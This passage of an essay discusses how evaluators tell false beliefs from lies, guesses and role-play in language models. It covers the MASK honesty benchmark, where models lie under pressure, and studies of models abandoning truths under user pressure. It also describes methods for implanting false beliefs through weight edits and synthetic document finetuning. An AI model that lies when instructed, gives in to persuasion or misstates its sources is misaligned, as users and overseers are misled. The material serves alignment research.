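| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

An ordinary quiz would mark "Sydney" wrong in both the second and third rows, so it wouldn't distinguish the lie from the false belief. "Knowledge" is also too strong a word for the benchmark's name, because a model can honestly state a false belief, as in the third row.

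The consistency checks are useful but fairly easy to pass. Suppose a model has no settled view and answers "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. Three independent answers would all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%, so over a third of such cases would pass the repetition check. The related questions are therefore important, because a model that is only guessing is less likely to pass those too.

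One group of examples, 27% of the held-back set according to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, has no belief check. In these examples, the prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers assume that the model believes the fact, which is reasonable when the model has no other information about it.

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, and the table shows five of them. In the cases not counted in the first two columns, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

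| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 44.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, lied half as often as GPT-4o but was right far less often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The correlation with honesty arises partly because small models have fewer consistent beliefs, and a model can't count as lying about something if it has no belief about it. The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, and it disappeared on the stricter ten-attempt measure.

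These percentages don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use. Contributors wrote the prompts while testing them against seven models, and Ren and colleagues removed prompts that didn't produce a deceptive response. The automatic grading also adds some error. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, it matched their final verdicts 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had been honest, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This supports the verdicts, because a model that sincerely believed its false statement should have stood by it. But GPT-4o might have reread the statement, noticed that it was false and concluded that it must have lied, even if it didn't have the true belief in mind when it wrote the statement.

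### Whether a model in a role is lying

MASK doesn't check whether a model intends to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to build in that intention by choosing scenarios where a false statement could plausibly mislead a user or the public. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that a model may be playing a deceptive character in these scenarios without intending to deceive. Its researchers asked several models whether they would expect to see prompts like MASK's in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of comparison prompts. This makes role-play a serious possibility, though a model that calls a prompt implausible when asked may not have registered this while responding to it.

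Researchers have since made these distinctions in different ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares a statement with the default belief of the assistant, the character that a chatbot normally presents. It counts a contradiction between the two even if the statement suits the role the model is playing. The study also found that earlier probes for lying failed under role-play. Many had learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in their training examples, such as whether the model was following its instructions.

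xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* takes the opposite approach. The company regraded MASK so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. On this "MASK-Rectified" test, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. A few months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had reported 27% on a differently modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. The drop from 27% to under 2% could come from better models, more lenient grading or both. Since xAI graded its own models, an outside group should test one model under both sets of rules.

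Other developers still report the original kind of score. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of around 45% for Code World Model, which Meta built for programming research, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. To interpret such scores, readers need to know how each report defines them. Scale Labs, for instance, reports the share of cases in which a model did *not* lie, so evasive answers raise the score. About 25% to 35% of responses on its leaderboard were evasive or came from models without a clear belief.

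Whether a role excuses a false statement seems to depend on what the audience expects. Theatregoers don't take an actor's lines as claims about the world, but readers expect a press statement to be true, so a press officer who knows it is false can't defend himself by saying he was only doing his job. An evaluator looking for false beliefs doesn't have to decide whether a model was lying or acting. If the model says Australia's capital is "Canberra" in a neutral setting and "Sydney" under pressure, the second answer is poor evidence in either case that it believes Sydney is the capital.

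### Whether confidence can be measured

A model that guesses should be less confident than one with a false belief, so measuring its confidence could help tell the two apart. But Keeling and Street doubt each of the three usual measures, for a different reason in each case.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. But replies vary by chance, so a model that reports 95% might report 80% on another attempt. A model could also give well-judged percentages by imitating a careful person, without those percentages reflecting any confidence of its own.

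Another measure is how often the model gives the same answer. This depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network first gives each possible token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose "Sydney" scores one point more than "Canberra" and no other token has a realistic chance. The model then answers "Sydney" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and 62% at 2. The network is the same in every case, so these percentages can't all be its credence that Sydney is the capital. Users can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes the answers look even more consistent.

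Keeling and Street think an evaluator could avoid these distortions by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. But they see no explanation of why the resulting proportion of answers should reveal a credence. The way people answer questions suggests that it needn't. Someone who is 70% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say "Sydney" every time and add that she isn't certain, rather than answer "Canberra" three times out of ten.

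The remaining measure reads the probabilities directly. Suppose an evaluator asks, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and finds these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% |
| "Sure", "absolutely" and other words for yes | 10% |
| "No" and other words for no | 20% |
| "Probably" | 12% |
| Irrelevant words | 8% |

If the model's credence that Sydney is the capital of Australia is the probability that it answers "Yes", the credence is 50%. Counting other ways of agreeing raises it to 60%. By the same method, the credence that Sydney is *not* the capital is 20%, but the two credences should add up to 100%. Dividing the probability of agreement by the combined probability of agreement and disagreement gives 60/80, or 75%. That leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and it isn't clear how to combine a 12% chance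 of saying "probably" with a 50% chance of saying "yes". The figures can also change if the evaluator asks "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" instead, although the proposition is the same.

These arguments are stronger against ascribing exact credences to a model than against ascribing beliefs to it. If a model answers "Sydney" 73 times in 100, an evaluator can't infer that it is 73% sure. But she can still get some evidence of what it believes by changing the wording, the setting and the stakes, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

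### The Sydney answer, counted

Suppose five models have answered "Sydney" to the user whose sister is moving to New South Wales. A travel agency that earns commission on hotels in Sydney uses Model C and has instructed it to steer customers there. Model D's instructions are to play a tour guide in a comedy sketch who mixes up his capitals. The other three have no special instructions.

The evaluator first repeats the original question 100 times at a temperature of 1. She then asks 40 reworded versions that all name the country. Next, she runs 20 tests of what follows from the answer. Ten are further questions from the user, such as whether the user's sister will live near the national parliament, and ten are tasks that the user never sees, such as addressing a letter to the parliament. Finally, she replaces any special instructions with an instruction to answer as a geography teacher, and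 asks the original question 20 times. The figures below are invented and show how many responses treat Sydney as the capital.

| Model | Original question (100) | Reworded (40) | Further questions (10) | Unseen tasks (10) | As a teacher (20) | Ascription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 19 | Falsely believes that Sydney is the capital |
| B | 41 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Has no settled belief and guessed |
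| C | 93 | 37 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Believes that Canberra is the capital and lied |
| D | 98 | 39 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Believes that Canberra is the capital and played a role |
| E | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | Misread the question |

Only model B stands out in the first column. Its other answers were Canberra (33 times) and Melbourne (26 times). Model E stands out on the reworded questions because it answers correctly once the country is clear. Giving model E the role of a teacher doesn't help because the question is still ambiguous.

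Models C and D have almost the same counts. Both write to the right city when the user isn't looking, and both give the right answer as a teacher. The evaluator can tell them apart only by considering who is supposed to believe the answer. The travel agency's customer is supposed to believe it, but the sketch's audience isn't.

Model A's pattern is good but not conclusive evidence of a false belief. Developers could have trained a model to treat Sydney as the capital in every setting while some part of the network still represented Canberra as the capital. To detect this, an evaluator would have to look for an internal representation of truth that meets conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's. Real counts will also be less clear-cut. If a model treated Sydney as the capital in 70 repetitions, 25 rewordings and half of the other tests, the evaluator should report those figures rather than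 choose between calling the pattern a weak belief and calling it a frequent guess.

### What happens when a user argues back

Beliefs should also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with claims people would hardly ever give up. They call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it, and expect a believer to protect it even when she can't answer an argument against it.

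They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In each conversation, the user put forward one of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The model rejected it, and the user then applied four kinds of pressure:

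- sceptical arguments, for example that the model only repeats its training data and can't check it;
- appeals to friendship and trust;
- use of the model's earlier concessions against it;
- criticism of how the model argues, such as pointing out that it always concedes a point and then backs away.

The user never offered evidence about the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. They didn't count hypothetical answers, or answers that admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the truth. They ran five fresh conversations for each model and claim, and a model failed on a claim if it gave in during at least one of them.

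Every model gave in at some point. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust moved all eight. Some 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and rejected the user's premises, but eventually gave in to sceptical arguments or criticism of their reasoning.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims weren't core beliefs for the models under the conditions they tested. That is a reasonable reading, but the study can't show how fragile the beliefs are, because it reports only whether a failure occurred, not how often, and the researchers adjusted their prompts until they found ones that worked. They didn't test trivial beliefs in the same conversations, so the models may still give up arithmetic less easily than, say, the name of a minor actor. They didn't test people either. The paper is also inconsistent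 about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave in or always ran for 20 turns, so the turn counts are harder to interpret.

In the sceptical arguments, the user tells the model that it doesn't *know* that the Earth is round, and then presses it to stop affirming this. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because someone can admit that she doesn't know something and still believe it. One of the prompts is aimed at models that respond this way. In it, the user complains that the model says it doesn't know the claim is true and then keeps "every practical implication of knowledge".

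A model can give in to a user without acquiring a false belief. If it suspends judgement, it has only withdrawn a true one, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this sort. Some models did endorse the falsehood. DeepSeek Reasoner wrote that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk with her. GPT-4o went further and described how ships and horizons would look on a flat Earth, which is similar to what an evaluator would expect from a believer. But a novelist could write the same description, and Sokol and colleagues accept that models giving such answers could have been pretending without saying so. An evaluator could check by giving the model a practical task later in the same conversation, such as planning the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the model treated the Earth as round, it was probably humouring the user.

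### What holds the belief

Even if GPT-4o did come to believe during one conversation that the Earth is flat, it would have rejected the idea in a conversation with the next user. So it is unclear whether the false belief belonged to the network with its trained weights, the character the network was producing, or something that exists only for one conversation.

Chalmers's suggestion that standing beliefs are in the weights fits model A's mistake about Sydney, which the model repeats in new conversations and in different roles. The suggestion doesn't fit the flat-Earth answer, because the conversation didn't change the weights.

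Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. The chatbot never settled on an object, though the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to treat the first answer as a report of what the chatbot had been thinking.

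On this view, a false belief can belong to a character and not to the network that produces it. An actor playing Othello doesn't share his false belief that Desdemona is unfaithful. Similarly, a model playing a doctor from the 1970s may say that stress causes ulcers. The doctor believes this in the story, but an evaluator learns little from it about what the model would say outside the story. The distinction is harder to apply to the assistant itself. If the assistant is one more character, then "the assistant's default belief", which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses as its standard, is also a character's belief. But developers train the model to produce this character almost all the time, and the character answers users' questions and carries out real tasks. Similarly, an actor who always played Othello, and acted on Othello's beliefs in his own life, would be hard to distinguish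 from someone who held them.

In the paper where he introduces quasi-beliefs, Chalmers leans towards ascribing them to an interlocutor tied to a particular conversation. This accounts for what a model picks up from a user. Suppose a user falsely tells a model that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last week, and the model books her a flight to Sydney to see the parliament. In another conversation, the same network books someone a flight to Canberra. The network would contradict itself if it held both beliefs. But if each conversation has its own believer, the first has a false belief and the second may know the truth.

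The choice also affects how much stability an evaluator should require. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' outputs are stable enough for belief, and the answer may differ for each candidate. A belief of the network should show up across conversations and roles, while a belief confined to one conversation needs only to last and guide what the model does there. An evaluator can therefore say that the model believed, during that conversation, that the capital had moved to Sydney. To make the claim without that limit, she needs evidence from other conversations too.

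## Falsehoods put into a model on purpose

When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the evaluator usually doesn't know where the mistake came from and may have to check that it is a mistake. Researchers can avoid both problems by putting a falsehood into a model themselves. They then know what the model should get wrong and why, and they can compare it with an unaltered copy. They still have to find out whether the model believes the falsehood.

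### Changing the board inside a model

An early experiment used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs flip to her colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a small language model on transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which reuses the model, reports that its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable move. The transcripts contained legal moves picked at random, so learning which moves were legal would help the model predict the next one, but learning how to win would not.

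The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activations until the probes read a different board, then let the model continue. Its predicted moves tended to fit the altered board, not the real one.

Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4. Black can play E4 because this traps the white disc. If the researchers turn D4 black inside the model, E4 no longer traps anything in that row, and the model should stop predicting it unless the move is legal for some other reason. The transcript is the same, so any difference in the prediction must come from the internal change.

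The altered state misrepresents the game and the model relies on it, as Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires. The board representation doesn't seem unique to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy. But the original Othello model can only output moves. Nobody can ask it why it thinks D4 is black or try to persuade it otherwise, so it can't show most of what we expect of a believer.

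### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Changes to activations last only as long as the game or conversation, so researchers have to change a model's weights to give it a lasting falsehood. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method for this called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and its best-known edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The method treats one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a memory. Multiplying W by a "key", which stands for the subject, gives a "value", which carries information about that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different kind of network, sets out the procedure. For the Eiffel Tower, the researchers would

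1. find the key k\* that the network computes for "the Eiffel Tower";
2. find a value v\* that makes the network continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome";
3. add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

Δ has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, so it is a simple change to a large matrix.

Such an edit changes more than one word of output. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, before and after an edit that moved the tower from Paris to Rome. Features related to Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features related to French history disappeared. One new feature responded strongly to a passage about rival popes in Rome and Avignon. But the new features could just reflect associations with the word "Rome". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would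 also expect a Roman hotel to have a view of it, and a feature for popes doesn't show that the model expects this.

The edits also work in only one direction. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who believes one of these sentences believes the other. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but omits it when asked to list Rome's landmarks, it may have learned little more than a new response to the tower's name.

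It isn't clear what a believer should infer from a one-sentence edit. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), raters judge whether longer passages written after an edit remain consistent with older facts. One sample passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and keeps its completion date of 1887, which counts as consistent. The tower was actually finished in 1889, so the test's list of facts contains an error. A model that believed the edit would also need a view on whether engineers had built the tower in Rome or moved it there, which the edit doesn't specify.

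*Believe It or Not* tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on more complicated falsehoods. The researchers split each falsehood into many single-sentence claims and edited them all into the models. The models often picked up one aspect of a falsehood but failed to form a coherent view, and they did poorly on almost every test. Adding more versions of each claim didn't help. AlphaEdit is designed for simple associations between a subject and an object, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. But a belief about the world normally comes with connected beliefs, and the edits did not produce them.

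### Training on invented documents

Synthetic document finetuning was the method that worked best in *Believe It or Not*. It resembles the way a model picks up common misconceptions in pre-training, except that researchers supply the text. They first write a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the falsehood is true, including background and consequences. A language model then generates types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, along with ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict this text, as in pre-training.

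For most tests, the researchers implanted one falsehood at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per falsehood to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each invented document with a fixed marker, because otherwise the model kept mentioning the falsehood in unrelated conversations. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For the prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per falsehood, and the researchers kept the best.

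One of the 24 falsehoods was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model would apply this claim, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that didn't state it:

- practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- questions about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs;
- rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

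The researchers also pressed the models to give up the falsehoods. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the falsehood, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood for four turns. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. The longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the models changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

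### Which falsehoods took hold

The results depended heavily on how plausible the falsehood was. The table also covers a test with probes, explained below.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Behaviour after document training | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Generally held, but the original model often leaned this way already | No |
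| Earlier event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Generally held under challenge | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held under challenge | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Applied in some tasks, but fragile under scrutiny | Yes |

Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but in the invented documents it passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers warned the models that they had learned something false, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that it had been defeated. Prompting had worked about as well as document training on the practical tasks and estimates, but its effects tended to disappear when the model was challenged.

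Training only partly instilled the falsehood about gravity, which was that the force between two bodies follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth rather than a quarter. The trained model used the false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An evaluator who gave the model only physics problems would conclude that it believed the law, but the criticism task casts doubt on that conclusion.

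Plausibility also predicted success within these groups. The probability the original model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most measures of how fully the model adopted a falsehood. The more plausible falsehoods typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 training documents, while egregious ones kept benefiting from more documents.

The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers picked real events that were surprising, so the original model already treated the false versions, in which the events didn't happen, as likely. The original model also refused to answer about half of the direct questions on these events, compared with a fifth for the trained model, and the reported rates exclude refusals. A model that agrees with a falsehood after training may therefore have changed little. The earlier events are a better test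 because the invented documents had to override what the model had already learned.

Larger models were no harder to mislead. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the effect stayed level or grew with size, and GPT-4.1 was among the most susceptible. All of these models are now old, so this doesn't show that the method would work as well on current ones.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some earlier work on document training but is more skeptical of the measurements. It suggests that models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could check. The gravity results fit this description well. For the Kansas vote, though, so many of the tendencies agree that the description seems compatible with belief.

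### Belief, repetition or supposition

A model that had only learned to repeat a sentence should do well on direct questions and badly on everything else. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context behaved somewhat like this. They answered direct questions in line with the falsehood but applied it much less in indirect tasks. Training on varied documents closed most of this gap. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

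This is good evidence against mere repetition, but some answers that look like inferences may have had close matches in the training text. The universe contexts described consequences of each falsehood, and 40,000 documents can cover many of them.

Supposition is harder to rule out. A physics student can assume that gravity follows an inverse cube law and correctly work out the consequences without believing it. The researchers tried to reproduce this by telling an ordinary model to *pretend* that a falsehood was true. It answered direct questions much as a document-trained model would, but dropped the falsehood far more often when told to scrutinise its reasoning. For the subtle errors and earlier events, it also held to the falsehood much less than the document-trained model did in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. This last comparison is especially useful because someone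 who is only supposing something should stop when the stakes are high.

Training a model to pretend had a different effect from training it on false text. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, it stopped giving the false answers once they removed the prompt. But when they put a notice at the top of every invented document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the notice made the training less effective only for egregious falsehoods.

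Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same effect in a wider range of models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. Models trained on documents that labelled a claim as false or as fiction came to treat the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that represent a claim as true. A model can learn the claim together with its negation, but further training tends to undo this.

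The wording of the warning may matter. In *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a forum user reports from informal experiments that a flat denial mostly failed to stop models from treating a claim as true, but that naming a known fiction author or having a credible expert reject the claim worked better. If that holds up, models are responding to the kinds of correction that ordinary text contains. A reader commenting on *Negation Neglect* asked whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory, for instance if the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic medal in a well-known novel and nobody online pointed out that he hadn't.

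These results make the origin of an implanted belief look strange, because a person who read 40,000 articles, each labelled as false, would not normally end up believing them. But a state's origin doesn't settle whether it is a belief, since people also acquire beliefs from advertising and from rumours they once knew to be false. The results are stronger evidence that the belief is unreasonable than that it isn't a belief.

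Evidence from inside the models is mixed. In *Believe It or Not*, ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes did the same for falsehoods given in a prompt, which the models abandoned under pressure, so such probes evidently don't distinguish beliefs from suppositions.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, each on a different subject, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. Without the true implanted claims, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting which claims came from invented documents. The probes picked out most of the falsehoods but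 missed the most plausible ones.

A probe's ability to pick out a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. One of the probes relied partly on features for conspiracy theories and false geography, but also on features for normality. The invented documents were unusually likely to describe their claims as surprising, so the probe may have been detecting surprise. It also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model represented some falsehoods a little like suppositions.

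The training also left traces where a belief would not normally show. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on five of these falsehoods, including those about cakes and Kansas. Researchers could tell what a model had been trained on from the differences between its activations and the original model's. *Believe It or Not* found such differences even on unrelated web text. A person who wrongly believes that cakes bake at 450°F doesn't think about ovens while reading about football. Mixing in ordinary text reduced the effect, so it seems to come from the narrow training and not from the false content.

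Belief explains the model's behaviour on the plausible falsehoods better than repetition or supposition does, at least on accounts such as Schwitzgebel's that define belief by what a system would do. For the inverse cube law, the evaluator should say only that the model uses the law in some settings and rejects it in others.

### Falsehoods supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for every falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about many falsehoods, with each document's falsehood in the slot before it, and then tested the model on falsehoods it had not been trained on. For example, they put in the slot the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and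 lies in the Himalayas, and asked the model roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often fell short because it went along with the claim but said where it had got it, as someone would when talking about an assumption she had been asked to make.

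In several tests, Sutradhar and Roger gave a grading model two descriptions, one of the real world and one of a world where the false claim was true, without telling it which was real. The grader had to pick the description that fitted the tested model's answer. This makes it harder for the grader to confuse what the tested model believes with what is true, as models often do with users' beliefs.

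The implanted claims were less robust than those from ordinary document training. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and models trained on documents about a single falsehood were better at maintaining it. To stop the model from citing the slot, Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning its source. This raised the scores, but it may have taught the model to hide the source rather than to believe the claim more. They point out that behaviour alone can't show which happened.

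They therefore used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle of the network into words the model is inclined to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained model did, and the trained model handled false claims in the slot much like true ones. This counts against the idea that the model was privately rejecting the claim while acting as if it were true. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model was supposing the claim, since a student working on a problem about inverse cube gravity needn't keep thinking that the law is false.

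The same study found that training a model on documents about a single falsehood also made it worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. The researchers tested this by asking models whether real entities, Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite were real or fictional. The model with the slot kept most of this ability. An evaluator who finds that a falsehood was successfully implanted should therefore also check unrelated claims, because the model may have acquired one false belief or may have become more inclined to treat anything as real.

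### If the implanted claim were true

Suppose researchers invent a story in which a small country has just moved its capital. They pick the country and the new city at random, but the government happens to have made that move. A model trained on documents that tell this story is in the same position as the one that read the hoax about Canberra. Any belief it has about the new capital is true only by luck, because the documents would have been the same if the government had done nothing. The evaluator therefore has good reason to deny that the model knows where the capital is, even though 40,000 documents seem to support its belief.

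It is less clear whether the model knows the 20 true claims that researchers implanted alongside 20 false ones. The researchers chose these claims because they were true, so the model's belief has a connection to the facts that the random story lacks. A teacher who makes up an anecdote to help her pupils remember a date has still taught them the date. But the model learned just as many falsehoods from the same kind of document. If an evaluator treats all 40 beliefs as products of one process, that process produces true beliefs only half the time, and the model could easily have been wrong. If she counts only the documents about a single true claim, the process looks reliable. This is the generality problem again, and knowing exactly how the belief got into the model doesn't solve it.

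The case for denying knowledge is clearer with Sutradhar and Roger's model. If someone puts "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" in the slot, the model will say so and act on it. But if it says so only because of the slot, it would have called New York the capital if someone had put that there instead. The evaluator has to empty the slot and ask again to find out whether the model knows the capital.
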